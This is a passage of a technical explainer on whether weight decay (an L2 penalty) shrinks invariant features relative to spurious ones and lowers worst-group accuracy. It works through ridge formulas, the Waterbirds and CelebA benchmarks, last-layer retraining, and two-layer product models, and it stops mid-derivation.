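# Does standard weight decay suppress invariant features and hurt minority groups under spurious correlations?

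## What do weight decay, invariant features and worst-group accuracy mean?

Weight decay shrinks all of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by the same small fraction at every training step. Practitioners routinely use it to keep weights from growing large and to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

Some of those accidents are spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. A model that depends on one does well on average and badly on the examples that break the pattern. Some argue that weight decay makes this problem worse, although it looks like a natural remedy. Their reasoning is that weight decay shrinks every weight by the same rule, so it may remove the model's reliable features and leave the unreliable ones.

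### Ordinary training and the penalty

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights w that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the terms in the sum.

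An L2 penalty, also called ridge, adds a charge for large weights. Training then minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the extra term is λw. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient by a small step, whose size η is the learning rate, and so the update becomes

w ← w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

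The factor (1 − ηλ) is the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, each step multiplies every weight by 0.99999, and a weight on which the loss did not depend would lose almost two thirds of its size in 100,000 steps. Where the loss does depend on a weight, the shrinking stops once the two terms cancel, at λw = −∇L. The rule is therefore the same for every weight but the outcome is not, because the outcome depends on how steeply the loss rises as that particular weight gets smaller. (Some papers leave out the one half in the penalty. That doubles the shrinkage for the same λ, so values of λ do not always carry over from one paper to the next.)

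*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the penalty and the shrinkage are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but not for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. Weight decay therefore has a coupled form, in which the penalty's gradient passes through the optimiser, and a decoupled form, used in AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly.

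### Invariant and spurious features

A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, which means that its relation to the label holds in every group or environment. Papers also call such features core, stable or causal. The landscape is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Below, u stands for the invariant feature and s for the spurious one.

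The same paper gives an example that can be solved by hand. Let u be a random number with variance σ². Let y be u plus noise, also of variance σ², and let s be y plus noise of variance 1. Environments differ in σ². A least-squares fit of y on u alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A fit on both features gives u the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and s the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 at σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 at σ² = 20. The weight on s changes with the environment, but ordinary training still puts nearly all the weight on s because s predicts y more accurately than u does in each training environment.

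That calculation includes no penalty. Models rely on shortcuts even without weight decay, so evidence against it would have to show that results on minority examples get worse as λ increases, not just that they are poor.

### Groups, and how to score them

The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so u is the bird and s is the background. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on land and water.

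The other common image benchmark is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give the sizes of the groups, each group being one combination of label and spurious feature:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
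|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | woman, blond | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | man, blond | 1,387 | 1% |

A minority group consists of the training examples in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. On Waterbirds, these are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the spurious feature is gender, which is a good sign of hair color only for men. Women appear in 94% of the "blond" images, but only about a quarter of the women are blond. Among the men, 98% are not blond, so the shortcut misclassifies the 1,387 men who are.

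Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy of any group. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right but every minority image wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with the usual penalty of λ = 0.0001. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group; on CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Average accuracy barely reflects the errors on small groups because it weights each group by its share of the training data. If a network misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land, its average would drop by less than half a point.

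Those same networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in even the worst group, so the failure shows up only on new images. Fitting every training example, so that the training loss is close to zero, is called interpolation. Two remedies use group labels during training. Reweighting multiplies the loss of minority examples so that each group counts equally, and group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

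Three more datasets recur in the experiments.

- **MultiNLI** asks whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither; negation words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.
- **CivilComments** asks whether an online comment is toxic; mentions of a gender, race, religion or sexual orientation are the spurious feature.
- **FMOW** asks what a satellite image shows, out of 62 kinds of building or land use, and its groups are regions of the world.

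FMOW fits the claim about weight decay only loosely. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets that includes CivilComments and FMOW, distinguishes changes in the proportions of known groups from shifts to domains absent from training. FMOW involves both, because some regions have few images and the test images come from later years than the training images. Its smallest groups are those under-represented regions, where a shortcut won't necessarily mislead the model.

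Waterbirds and CelebA are still standard datasets, used for instance in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026). Waterbirds has 56 training images in its smallest group, so results on it can depend on very few images, and some of its labels are wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

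### Reading a feature out of a network

A deep network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a score for each label. A network can therefore misclassify waterbirds on land for two reasons. The representation may hold too little information about the bird, or it may hold enough but the final layer gives that information a low weight and the background a high one.

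Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to tell these apart. Their method, deep feature reweighting or DFR, goes like this:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data and keep the same number of examples from each group, so that s no longer predicts y.
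4. Fit a new linear layer on the frozen representations of those examples.

The balanced set can be tiny. In Waterbirds, the smallest held-out groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set has at most 532 images in total. Step 4 fits an ordinary logistic regression to each of ten random balanced subsets, with a penalty that favours using few of the representation's numbers, and averages the results.

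If the new layer does well on the worst group, the old representation must have contained the invariant feature. The new layer mostly did well, raising worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a Waterbirds network without refitting it. The network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, against 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognize birds nearly as well from unbalanced data, but the backgrounds had been overriding the bird features in its predictions.

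Sometimes the information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit revealed the label in every training example, the new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy.

Last-layer retraining has some limits as a way to measure the effects of weight decay. Izmailov and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, but not on Waterbirds. It scored 88.2%, against 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. Most of what last-layer retraining finds on Waterbirds was therefore in the network before anyone chose a λ for the task, so Waterbirds is a weak place to look for damage to the representation. Training can make more of a difference on CelebA and FMOW.

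Last-layer retraining is also mostly insensitive to a feature's size. A new last layer can amplify a weak signal, so a feature could shrink tenfold and still be decoded well, provided it stayed well above the noise. A high score after retraining therefore shows that the feature can be decoded, not that weight decay left it unchanged. Izmailov and colleagues also fit the new layer to predict s instead of y, to measure how much of the spurious feature remains in the representation.

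### One claim, three parts

The nearest published statement of the argument against weight decay comes from Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* They argue that regularisation, the family of methods to which the L2 penalty belongs, can "overregularize" and suppress causal features along with spurious ones, and that it removes a shortcut completely only under certain conditions. The full claim goes a step further, and it helps to take it in pieces:

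1. Weight decay shrinks the invariant feature.
2. It fails to remove the spurious feature.
3. Worst-group accuracy falls as a result.

Any of these can hold without the others. Decay might shrink u but shrink s even more, in which case minority groups would gain. Or s might remain unchanged in the representation and do no harm because the last layer ignores it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy rises with a classifier's alignment to the core features and falls with its dependence on the spurious ones, and that acting on either helps, which is some evidence that the two features need to be measured separately. Only comparing the same training at several values of λ can establish that decay lowers worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer of each of those models then shows whether the last layer or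 the representation is responsible. If accuracy recovers, decay has changed the last layer's weighting, and if it stays low, the representation has lost information.

Weight decay can "shrink" an invariant feature in absolute terms or relative to the spurious feature. For example, a linear classifier can have an invariant feature u and a spurious feature s, each +1 or −1, and predict the label +1 when the score w_u·u + w_s·s is positive. u always agrees with the label, while s agrees with it on majority examples and disagrees on minority examples. If both weights are positive, the classifier gets minority examples right exactly when w_u is larger than w_s. If training without decay gives w_u = 2 and w_s = 1.5, decay that halves both weights leaves 1 and 0.75. The invariant feature has lost half its weight and the model is less confident, but its predictions stay the same. If decay instead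 leaves w_u = 0.5 and w_s = 1, the classifier still gets majority examples right, with a score of 1.5 in favour of the true label, but gets every minority example wrong.

Weight decay shrinks weights, so it will almost certainly shrink the invariant feature's weight in absolute terms. The harm in this example comes entirely from that weight shrinking relative to the spurious feature's, which lowers the ratio w_u/w_s. An equal penalty on both weights could lower that ratio, leave it unchanged or raise it.

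## How can an equal penalty favour the spurious feature in a linear model?

In a linear model with squared error and an L2 penalty, the weights on u and s have exact formulas. The formulas show that an equal penalty can move weight from u to s, even when s would get zero weight without the penalty. The reverse can also happen, depending on how large s is and how noisy u is.

### A two-feature example

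Let u and t each be +1 or −1, equally often. They agree on 95% of the examples and disagree on the other 5%, so their correlation is ρ = 0.9. The label is y = u. The model sees u and s = σt, where σ sets the size of the spurious feature, and it predicts w_u·u + w_s·s. Training minimises half the mean squared error plus (λ/2)(w_u² + w_s²), on enough data for averages to match their expected values. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

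(1 + λ)w_u + ρσw_s = 1

ρσw_u + (σ² + λ)w_s = ρσ

The solution is

w_u = (σ² + λ − ρ²σ²)/D and w_s = λρσ/D, where D = (1 + λ)(σ² + λ) − ρ²σ²

The numerator of w_s contains λ, so the spurious feature gets no weight without a penalty and some weight with any positive penalty. On majority examples t = u, so the score in favour of the true label is w_u + σw_s. On minority examples t = −u, so the score is w_u − σw_s, which must be positive for the prediction to be correct.

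| σ | λ | w_u | w_s | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.808 | 0.247 | 0.932 | 0.685 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.456 | 0.196 | 0.554 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.655 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.142 | 0.961 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.793 | −0.272 |

The squared penalty is smaller when a prediction is spread over two correlated features than when it relies on one. With σ = 1, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give majority examples a score of 1, but the squared weights sum to 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Spreading the weight also lowers the score of minority examples from 1 to 0, which adds only 0.05 to the mean squared error because they make up 5% of the data. When λ exceeds 0.1, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so (0.5, 0.5) has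 the lower total loss.

For σ = 1, the majority score is 1.9/(1.9 + λ) and the minority score is 0.1/(0.1 + λ), where 1.9 and 0.1 are the variances of the data along the directions (u + t)/√2 and (u − t)/√2. Only the second direction separates u from t. It is zero except on minority examples, so its variance is twice the minority's share of the data. An L2 penalty shrinks low-variance directions most, so it shrinks whatever distinguishes u from s because the two rarely differ in the data, not because u is invariant.

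By the same formula, a routine penalty would do almost nothing in this linear model. The minority score halves when λ is 0.1, twice the minority's share. At λ = 0.0001, the usual setting that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, it would fall by a thousandth. That number doesn't carry over to deep networks, which use a different loss and have features on other scales.

### The size of the spurious feature

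Rearranging w_u > σw_s gives the condition for a correct answer on the minority:

σ²(1 − ρ²) + λ(1 − ρσ²) > 0

If ρσ² is at most 1, the left side is positive for every λ. With ρ = 0.9 this covers every σ up to about 1.05, and no penalty, however strong, makes the model misclassify the minority. Its score just approaches zero along with everything else. For larger σ, the minority's prediction changes sign at

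λ = σ²(1 − ρ²)/(ρσ² − 1)

which is 0.29 for σ = 2 and 0.22 for σ = 5.

A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. At σ = 2, a weight of 0.5 on s contributes as much as a weight of 1 on u, at a quarter of the penalty. The outcome therefore depends on arbitrary choices such as units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the feature by 100. Without a penalty, the fitted weight would fall by the same factor and the predictions would stay the same. Weight decay favours the centimetre version because it achieves the same effect with a much smaller penalty.

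Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the general rule by rewriting the model in coordinates where every direction has variance 1. In those coordinates, the L2 penalty is the sum of v²/e over all directions, where v is the weight on a direction and e is that direction's original variance. A direction with a tenth of another's variance therefore incurs ten times the penalty for the same contribution to the score.

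Their remedy, whitening, transforms the data before the model is fitted so that all directions have equal variance. In the two-feature example, the solution becomes w_u = 1/(1 + λ) and w_s = 0, so the penalty shrinks the predictions without moving any weight to s. Standardising, which is more common, scales each feature separately to variance 1. In the example this only sets σ = 1, which prevents the change of sign but leaves the features correlated, so the penalty still shifts weight to s.

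Holstege and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated examples with a 10% minority, a spurious feature scaled up five times and a varying number of pure noise features. Ordinary logistic regression fitted the majority examples using the spurious feature and, given enough noise features, fitted the minority examples using the noise. After whitening, worst-group accuracy on new data was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

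### When the invariant feature is noisy

The example so far is unfavourable to weight decay, because u predicts the label perfectly and a model without a penalty has no use for s. Suppose instead that the model sees u plus independent noise of variance ν. The same two equations, with 1 + ν + λ in place of 1 + λ, now give

σw_s/w_u = ρσ²(ν + λ)/(σ²(1 − ρ²) + λ)

This is the spurious feature's contribution relative to the invariant feature's, and a smaller value is better for the minority. At λ = 0 the value is no longer zero, because s helps to correct the noise in u. As λ grows, the value rises if ν is below σ²(1 − ρ²) and falls if ν is above it. For σ = 1, this threshold is ν = 0.19.

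In the version of the example with ν = 0.5 and Gaussian noise, weight decay strengthens the invariant feature and helps the minority. Without a penalty, w_u is 0.275, w_s is 0.652, and the model classifies about 3% of minority examples correctly. As λ increases, w_u grows at first, reaching 0.315 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, w_u is 0.284, w_s is 0.322, and minority accuracy is about 42%. Minority accuracy approaches 56% with a very strong penalty, and majority accuracy stays above 99% throughout.

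Both cases follow from how the penalty changes the ratio of the weights. Without a penalty, the weights are those of ordinary least squares. As λ grows very large, they become proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) point out in *Pretty Linear Liars*. In a two-feature model, the ratio moves steadily from the first value to the second. The penalty hurts the minority if least squares gives s less weight relative to u than the covariances would, and helps if it gives s more. It helps in the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where s is a noisy copy of the label. At σ² = 10, least squares gives s ten times the weight of u, and a strong L2 penalty would reduce that to twice. Whitening would not help in such cases because it keeps the ratio at its least-squares value.

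A penalty can also suppress spurious features that have very little variance. For any direction uncorrelated with the others, the fitted weight is its covariance with the target divided by the sum of its variance and λ. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has some covariance with the target by chance. Without the penalty, dividing that covariance by a tiny variance gives a large weight. Adding λ keeps the denominator away from zero.

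Emneby and colleagues demonstrated this with linear models that read a person's year of birth from the internal values of the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts with 4,096 values each. To test whether the network used the fitted direction, they swapped the values along it between two people and compared the decade the network then predicted with the second person's. The squared error was 13.7 without a penalty, the same as with no swap. With the best L2 penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction optimised for the swap itself. Penalties stronger than that gave worse results. The experiment does not test minority groups, because "spurious" here means that the network does not use the direction, but it shows that an equal penalty can remove the spurious signal when that signal is faint.

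### Many features and limited data

Real inputs have many correlated features and a limited number of examples. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this case. In their model u and s are each a list of d numbers. The label is a linear function of u plus noise, and s adds nothing about the label that u does not already give. To measure how far a trained model f relies on s, they replace u with an unrelated draw ũ and compute

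C = Cov(f(ũ, s), y)

where y is still the label that went with the original u. For a photograph of a boat on blue water, this is like pasting a truck over the boat and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". A model that ignores s has C = 0. In the two-feature example C equals ρσw_s. The measure also has a bearing on accuracy: if predictions and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on data where u and s are independent is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²).

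Without a penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise if the data determine a unique solution, which requires at least 2d examples. Least squares then returns the true weights, which are zero on s, plus an error that comes only from the label noise.

Their Theorem 1 gives C when there is a penalty. If n and d are both large and of comparable size, C is very likely to be close to

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ

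where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole input and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The number τ is an effective penalty that solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ]

The right side is positive, so τ is larger than λ, and scarce data act like an additional penalty. With unlimited data, τ equals λ, and the formula gives λρ²σ²/D in the two-feature example, which is again ρσw_s.

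Bombari and Mondelli then derive upper bounds on C that depend on two properties of the data. The first is the Schur complement, Σ_ss − Σ_suΣ_uu⁻¹Σ_us, where the subscripts denote blocks of the covariance matrix. It measures how much s still varies once u is known, and it equals σ²(1 − ρ²) in the two-feature example. The second is the variance of s along the direction in which it varies most. They treat this as a measure of how simple the spurious feature is, since most of the variance in a plain blue background lies in a few directions.

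For weak penalties the bound grows in proportion to τ, and it is looser when s is simple and when u nearly determines s. For strong penalties C falls roughly as 1/τ, because all the model's outputs shrink. So C starts near zero, rises and then falls. If the core features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, C keeps rising at least until τ reaches the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement. In the two-feature example with σ = 1, that point is λ = 0.44, which is exactly where w_s reaches its maximum of 0.313.

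People usually choose the λ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data resembling the training data. A small penalty lowers that loss because it reduces the error caused by noisy labels. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature, the loss starts rising again as λ grows before C stops rising. The λ with the lowest loss therefore lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing. A model tuned for average performance will rely partly on s, and the loss won't show this as a problem because s helps to predict labels in data of that kind. The theorem doesn't establish how large C is at that λ, and C may be negligible if data are plentiful and the best λ is tiny.

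Their experiments follow the predicted curve. On Gaussian data with d = 400, C rose until λ was about 1. On Color-MNIST, here limited to handwritten zeros and ones whose colour matched the digit in more than 90% of the training images, C rose until λ was about 10. In both, around λ = 0.1, the ordinary test loss fell while C rose. They also tested photographs, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, with the central 22 × 22 pixels as u and the border as s. Adding noise to the border spread its variance over more directions. With λ fixed at 1, noisier borders produced a smaller C and a higher loss on ordinary test images, as one would expect if the model had been using blue borders to recognise boats. The loss on images with shuffled borders rose and fell with C.

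The zero starting point disappears in larger models. Bombari and Mondelli study a random-features model, which passes the input through a fixed random layer of p neurons and trains only the output weights. When p is much larger than n, its predictions match those of linear regression with the penalty

λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p)

Here μ₁ measures the linear part of the neurons' activation function and μ̃ measures the nonlinear part. The first term is positive even at λ = 0. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, it is about 0.05 for the common tanh activation and about 0.005 for an activation chosen to be nearly linear. As predicted, without a penalty, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear activation. A two-layer network trained on Color-MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had a substantial C with almost no penalty.

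That result supports the mechanism behind the case against weight decay, since a wide model relies on s for the same reason that a penalised linear model does. But it also means that switching weight decay off won't remove the problem. The formula divides the λ that a practitioner controls by p, so in this model λ has less influence as the layer gets wider.

### Does an L2 penalty always shrink the shortcut?

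Hong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about L2. Their linear model has known causes of the label, unknown causes, and shortcuts. The unknown causes and the shortcuts come from the same feature extractor, so nobody can tell them apart and an ordinary penalty has to treat them alike. Their L2 penalty does not apply to the known causes. They state in Proposition 1(ii) that the size of the shortcut's weight, |w_s|, is never larger with the L2 penalty than without it. The proposition gives no such guarantee for L1, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, or for EYE, which combines L1 and L2.

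The two-feature example contradicts the statement about L2. It fits that statement's setting, with u as an unknown cause, and adding a known cause unrelated to u and s would not change their weights. But w_s rises from 0 without a penalty to 0.225 at λ = 0.1.

The error is in the last step of the proof. In their supplement, Hong and colleagues rotate the penalised features into uncorrelated directions, and the weight along each direction does shrink as λ grows. They then treat these rotated weights as the weights of individual features, without rotating back. With σ = 1, the rotated directions are the sum and the difference of u and t. The weights along them both start at 0.707, and at λ = 0.1 they have fallen to 0.672 and 0.354. The weight on s is the difference between these two weights divided by √2, so it rises from zero because the penalty shrinks the second weight faster. The argument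 establishes only that the sum of the squares of the penalised weights goes down.

Proposition 2 asks when a penalty eliminates a shortcut entirely. It assumes one known cause c and one unknown cause u, with y = β_c·c + β_u·u, and a shortcut that is an exact combination of the two, s = δ_c·c + δ_u·u. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the penalty decides among them. For L2, the condition printed in the proposition differs from the one that the supplement derives. The derived condition, with an equal penalty on all three features, simplifies to

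δ_cβ_c + δ_uβ_u = 0

For uncorrelated causes of equal variance, the left side is proportional to the covariance between s and y. An equal L2 penalty therefore eliminates a redundant feature completely only if the feature is uncorrelated with the label. Shortcuts are correlated with the label, so they keep some weight.

If the penalty exempts c, as in their experiments, the cheapest perfect fit gives the shortcut a weight of δ_uβ_u/(1 + δ_u²). This is zero only when s has nothing to do with the unknown cause, and their synthetic experiments show the same pattern. They generated labels as y = 4c₁ − ½c₂ + u₁ + 2u₂ and added one of three shortcuts:

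- With s = 1.5c₁ − 0.5c₂, a combination of known causes only, every penalty removed the shortcut.
- With s = −0.5c₂ + u₁ + 2u₂, L1 put all the weight on s and L2 divided it between s and the unknown causes. Both made the model depend on s more than it did without a penalty.
- With s equal to the label plus noise, L1, L2 and EYE all failed to reduce the model's dependence on it.

In the second case, with standardised inputs and a very small L2 penalty, the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm gives u₁ and u₂ weights of 0.51 and 1.02, about half their true values, and gives s a weight of 1.12. The penalty over-regularises the causal features even though the model fits the training data perfectly.

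Hong and colleagues also varied how strongly s correlated with the unknown cause in training, and measured the mean squared error on test data where s was pure noise:

| Training correlation of s and u | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Causal-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.06 | 0.659 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.0002 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.0002 |
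| 0.24 | 0.437 | 0.000 | 1.019 | 0.0002 |
| 0.33 | 0.332 | 0.000 | 1.318 | 0.0002 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.480 | 0.0002 |

L2 starts far better than no penalty but ends six times worse. The training error was practically zero in every cell, so the training data must have allowed many near-perfect fits. The training procedure determined which one the unpenalised model reached. Bombari and Mondelli's theory has a different baseline, in which the data uniquely determine the true weights.

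The last column gives the errors for a penalty that divides each feature's λ by an estimate of its causal effect on the label. The errors are tiny, but the experimenters set the estimates by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so the shortcut's penalty was a thousand times heavier than that of the causes. The result shows what an unequal penalty can achieve when the spurious feature is already known, but not how to identify that feature.

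On real data the results were mixed. In the version of Colored-MNIST used, the colour always matched the class in training and always contradicted it in testing. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. The AUC runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks one class above the other. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the shortcut, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also made predictions worse. On hospital records from the MIMIC database, where the task was to predict the length of an intensive care stay, the penalties did not reliably remove ten artificial shortcuts built from the answer.

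In both Colored-MNIST and MultiNLI, every method except the causal-effect penalty pushed the weights on the unknown causes towards zero, while the weights on the shortcuts remained spread out. This is the paper's most direct evidence that equal penalties suppress causal features and keep spurious ones. Test performance on Colored-MNIST was still good, probably because the known causes were enough to solve the task. These features came from a network trained on images with random colours, and the L2 penalty did not apply to them. Ordinary weight decay does not exempt any features in this way. The training sets also contained no minority examples, so these experiments can't show how decay affects a small group that is present in training.

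### Absolute and relative measures

Bombari and Mondelli can say that L2 creates reliance on a spurious feature, and Hong and colleagues that it mitigates it, partly because the answer depends on the measure and on the range of λ. These are the weights in the two-feature example with σ = 1:

| λ | w_u | w_s | w_s/w_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.76 |
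| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

The relative weight on the spurious feature rises throughout the range from λ = 0 to λ = 10, but its absolute weight, w_s, falls by almost three quarters between λ = 1 and λ = 10. Someone who looked only at w_s over that second range would conclude that the penalty removed most of the problem, even though comparing λ = 0 with λ = 1 suggests that the penalty created it.

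C is also an absolute measure, and it can fall without helping the minority. At σ = 2, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts C from 0.48 to 0.21, but the model misclassifies every minority example at both values. For worst-group accuracy, therefore, the relative measure is the one that matters. The absolute measures are more useful in regression, where the size of a prediction matters.

Relative measures can also mislead. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) studied L2-penalised random-features models on two equally large groups with different true weights and no spurious correlation. They divided the gap in test error between the groups under one shared model by the gap under two separate models, one for each group. This ratio was generally above 1 when there were more parameters than examples and below 1 when there were fewer, and strengthening the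 penalty brought it close to 1 in both cases. A ratio of 1 means only that the shared model has as large a gap between the groups as the separate models do, so it doesn't show that the shared model is fair.

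## Does the linear argument hold for neural networks?

The ridge formulas describe a model with one weight per feature. A network multiplies weights from successive layers, and weight decay shrinks each of those weights. The effect can match the ridge results or reverse them, depending on how the layers connect the features. Networks also learn shortcuts without weight decay, which makes it harder to isolate what weight decay contributes.

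### Two layers can turn the penalty into a threshold

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study about the smallest network possible. It multiplies a feature by β = wθ, where w and θ are weights in successive layers and weight decay acts on both. Apart from a constant, training minimises

−awθ + (m/2)w²θ² + (μ/2)(w² + θ²)

Here a is the average product of the feature and the label, which is their correlation if both are standardised. The number m is the curvature of the loss, and for squared error it equals the feature's mean square. The letter μ stands for the strength of weight decay, which was λ in the ridge formulas. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

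μw = θ(a − mβ) and μθ = w(a − mβ)

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling wθ leaves (a − mβ)² = μ². The learned loading, meaning the size of β, is therefore

|β| = max(|a| − μ, 0)/m

A ridge penalty on a single weight would shrink the weight's magnitude to |a|/(m + λ), which never reaches zero. In the product model, decay subtracts a fixed amount and removes every feature whose |a| is at most μ. Wang and colleagues compare this to a magnet losing its magnetisation at a critical temperature, and they take their mathematics from Landau's theory of such transitions.

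The threshold arises because an L2 penalty on w and θ acts as an L1 penalty on their product, β. For a given β, the penalty is smallest when w and θ both have magnitude √|β|, and it then equals μ|β|.

Nothing in the formula depends on whether a feature is stable across environments. With m = 1, an invariant feature with a = 0.3 and a spurious one with a = 0.6 get these loadings:

| μ | Invariant feature, a = 0.3 | Spurious feature, a = 0.6 |
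|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

At μ = 0.4 the model has lost the invariant feature and kept the shortcut, as the argument against weight decay predicts. But decay favours whichever feature predicts the training labels more strongly. If the signals are reversed, to 0.6 for the invariant feature and 0.3 for the spurious one, the same decay removes the shortcut and keeps the invariant feature.

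The table's results assume that each feature is alone in the model. Two features that both predict the label usually correlate with each other, so the stronger one explains part of the weaker one's correlation with the label. If u and s are related only through the label, their correlation is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Minimising over both weights at once then removes u at μ = 0.23 instead of 0.3.

### The wiring of the network matters

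The two-feature example from the ridge analysis, with ρ = 0.9, comes out differently in the product model. At σ = 1, ridge moved weight to s because spreading the weight lowers the sum of squares. In the product model, decay penalizes the sum of absolute values, and spreading does not lower that sum because (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both add up to 1. The loading on s therefore stays at exactly zero, however strong the decay.

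The shortcut gains weight only if ρσ exceeds 1, so its size still matters. At σ = 2, the loadings are 1 − 2.89μ on u and 1.05μ on s until the loading on u reaches zero. The model starts to misclassify the minority at μ = 0.2.

This result depends on giving each feature its own pair of weights. In a fully connected linear network, every hidden unit can combine all the features. The smallest penalty for overall weights w_u and w_s is then μ√(w_u² + w_s²), and the minimum is a ridge solution with λ = μ/√(w_u² + w_s²). For σ = 1, setting μ = 0.076 gives the same weights as ridge at λ = 0.1, 0.725 and 0.225. The linear argument therefore holds in full for the fully connected two-layer network but fails for the one with separate weight pairs, although both have the same penalty on every weight. Practical networks are nonlinear and don't exactly match either one.

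### Adding a penalty for instability

Wang and colleagues are mainly interested in penalties that treat stable and unstable features differently. They add a term (κγ/2)w², where γ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between training environments and κ is the strength of the new penalty. The same steps as before give

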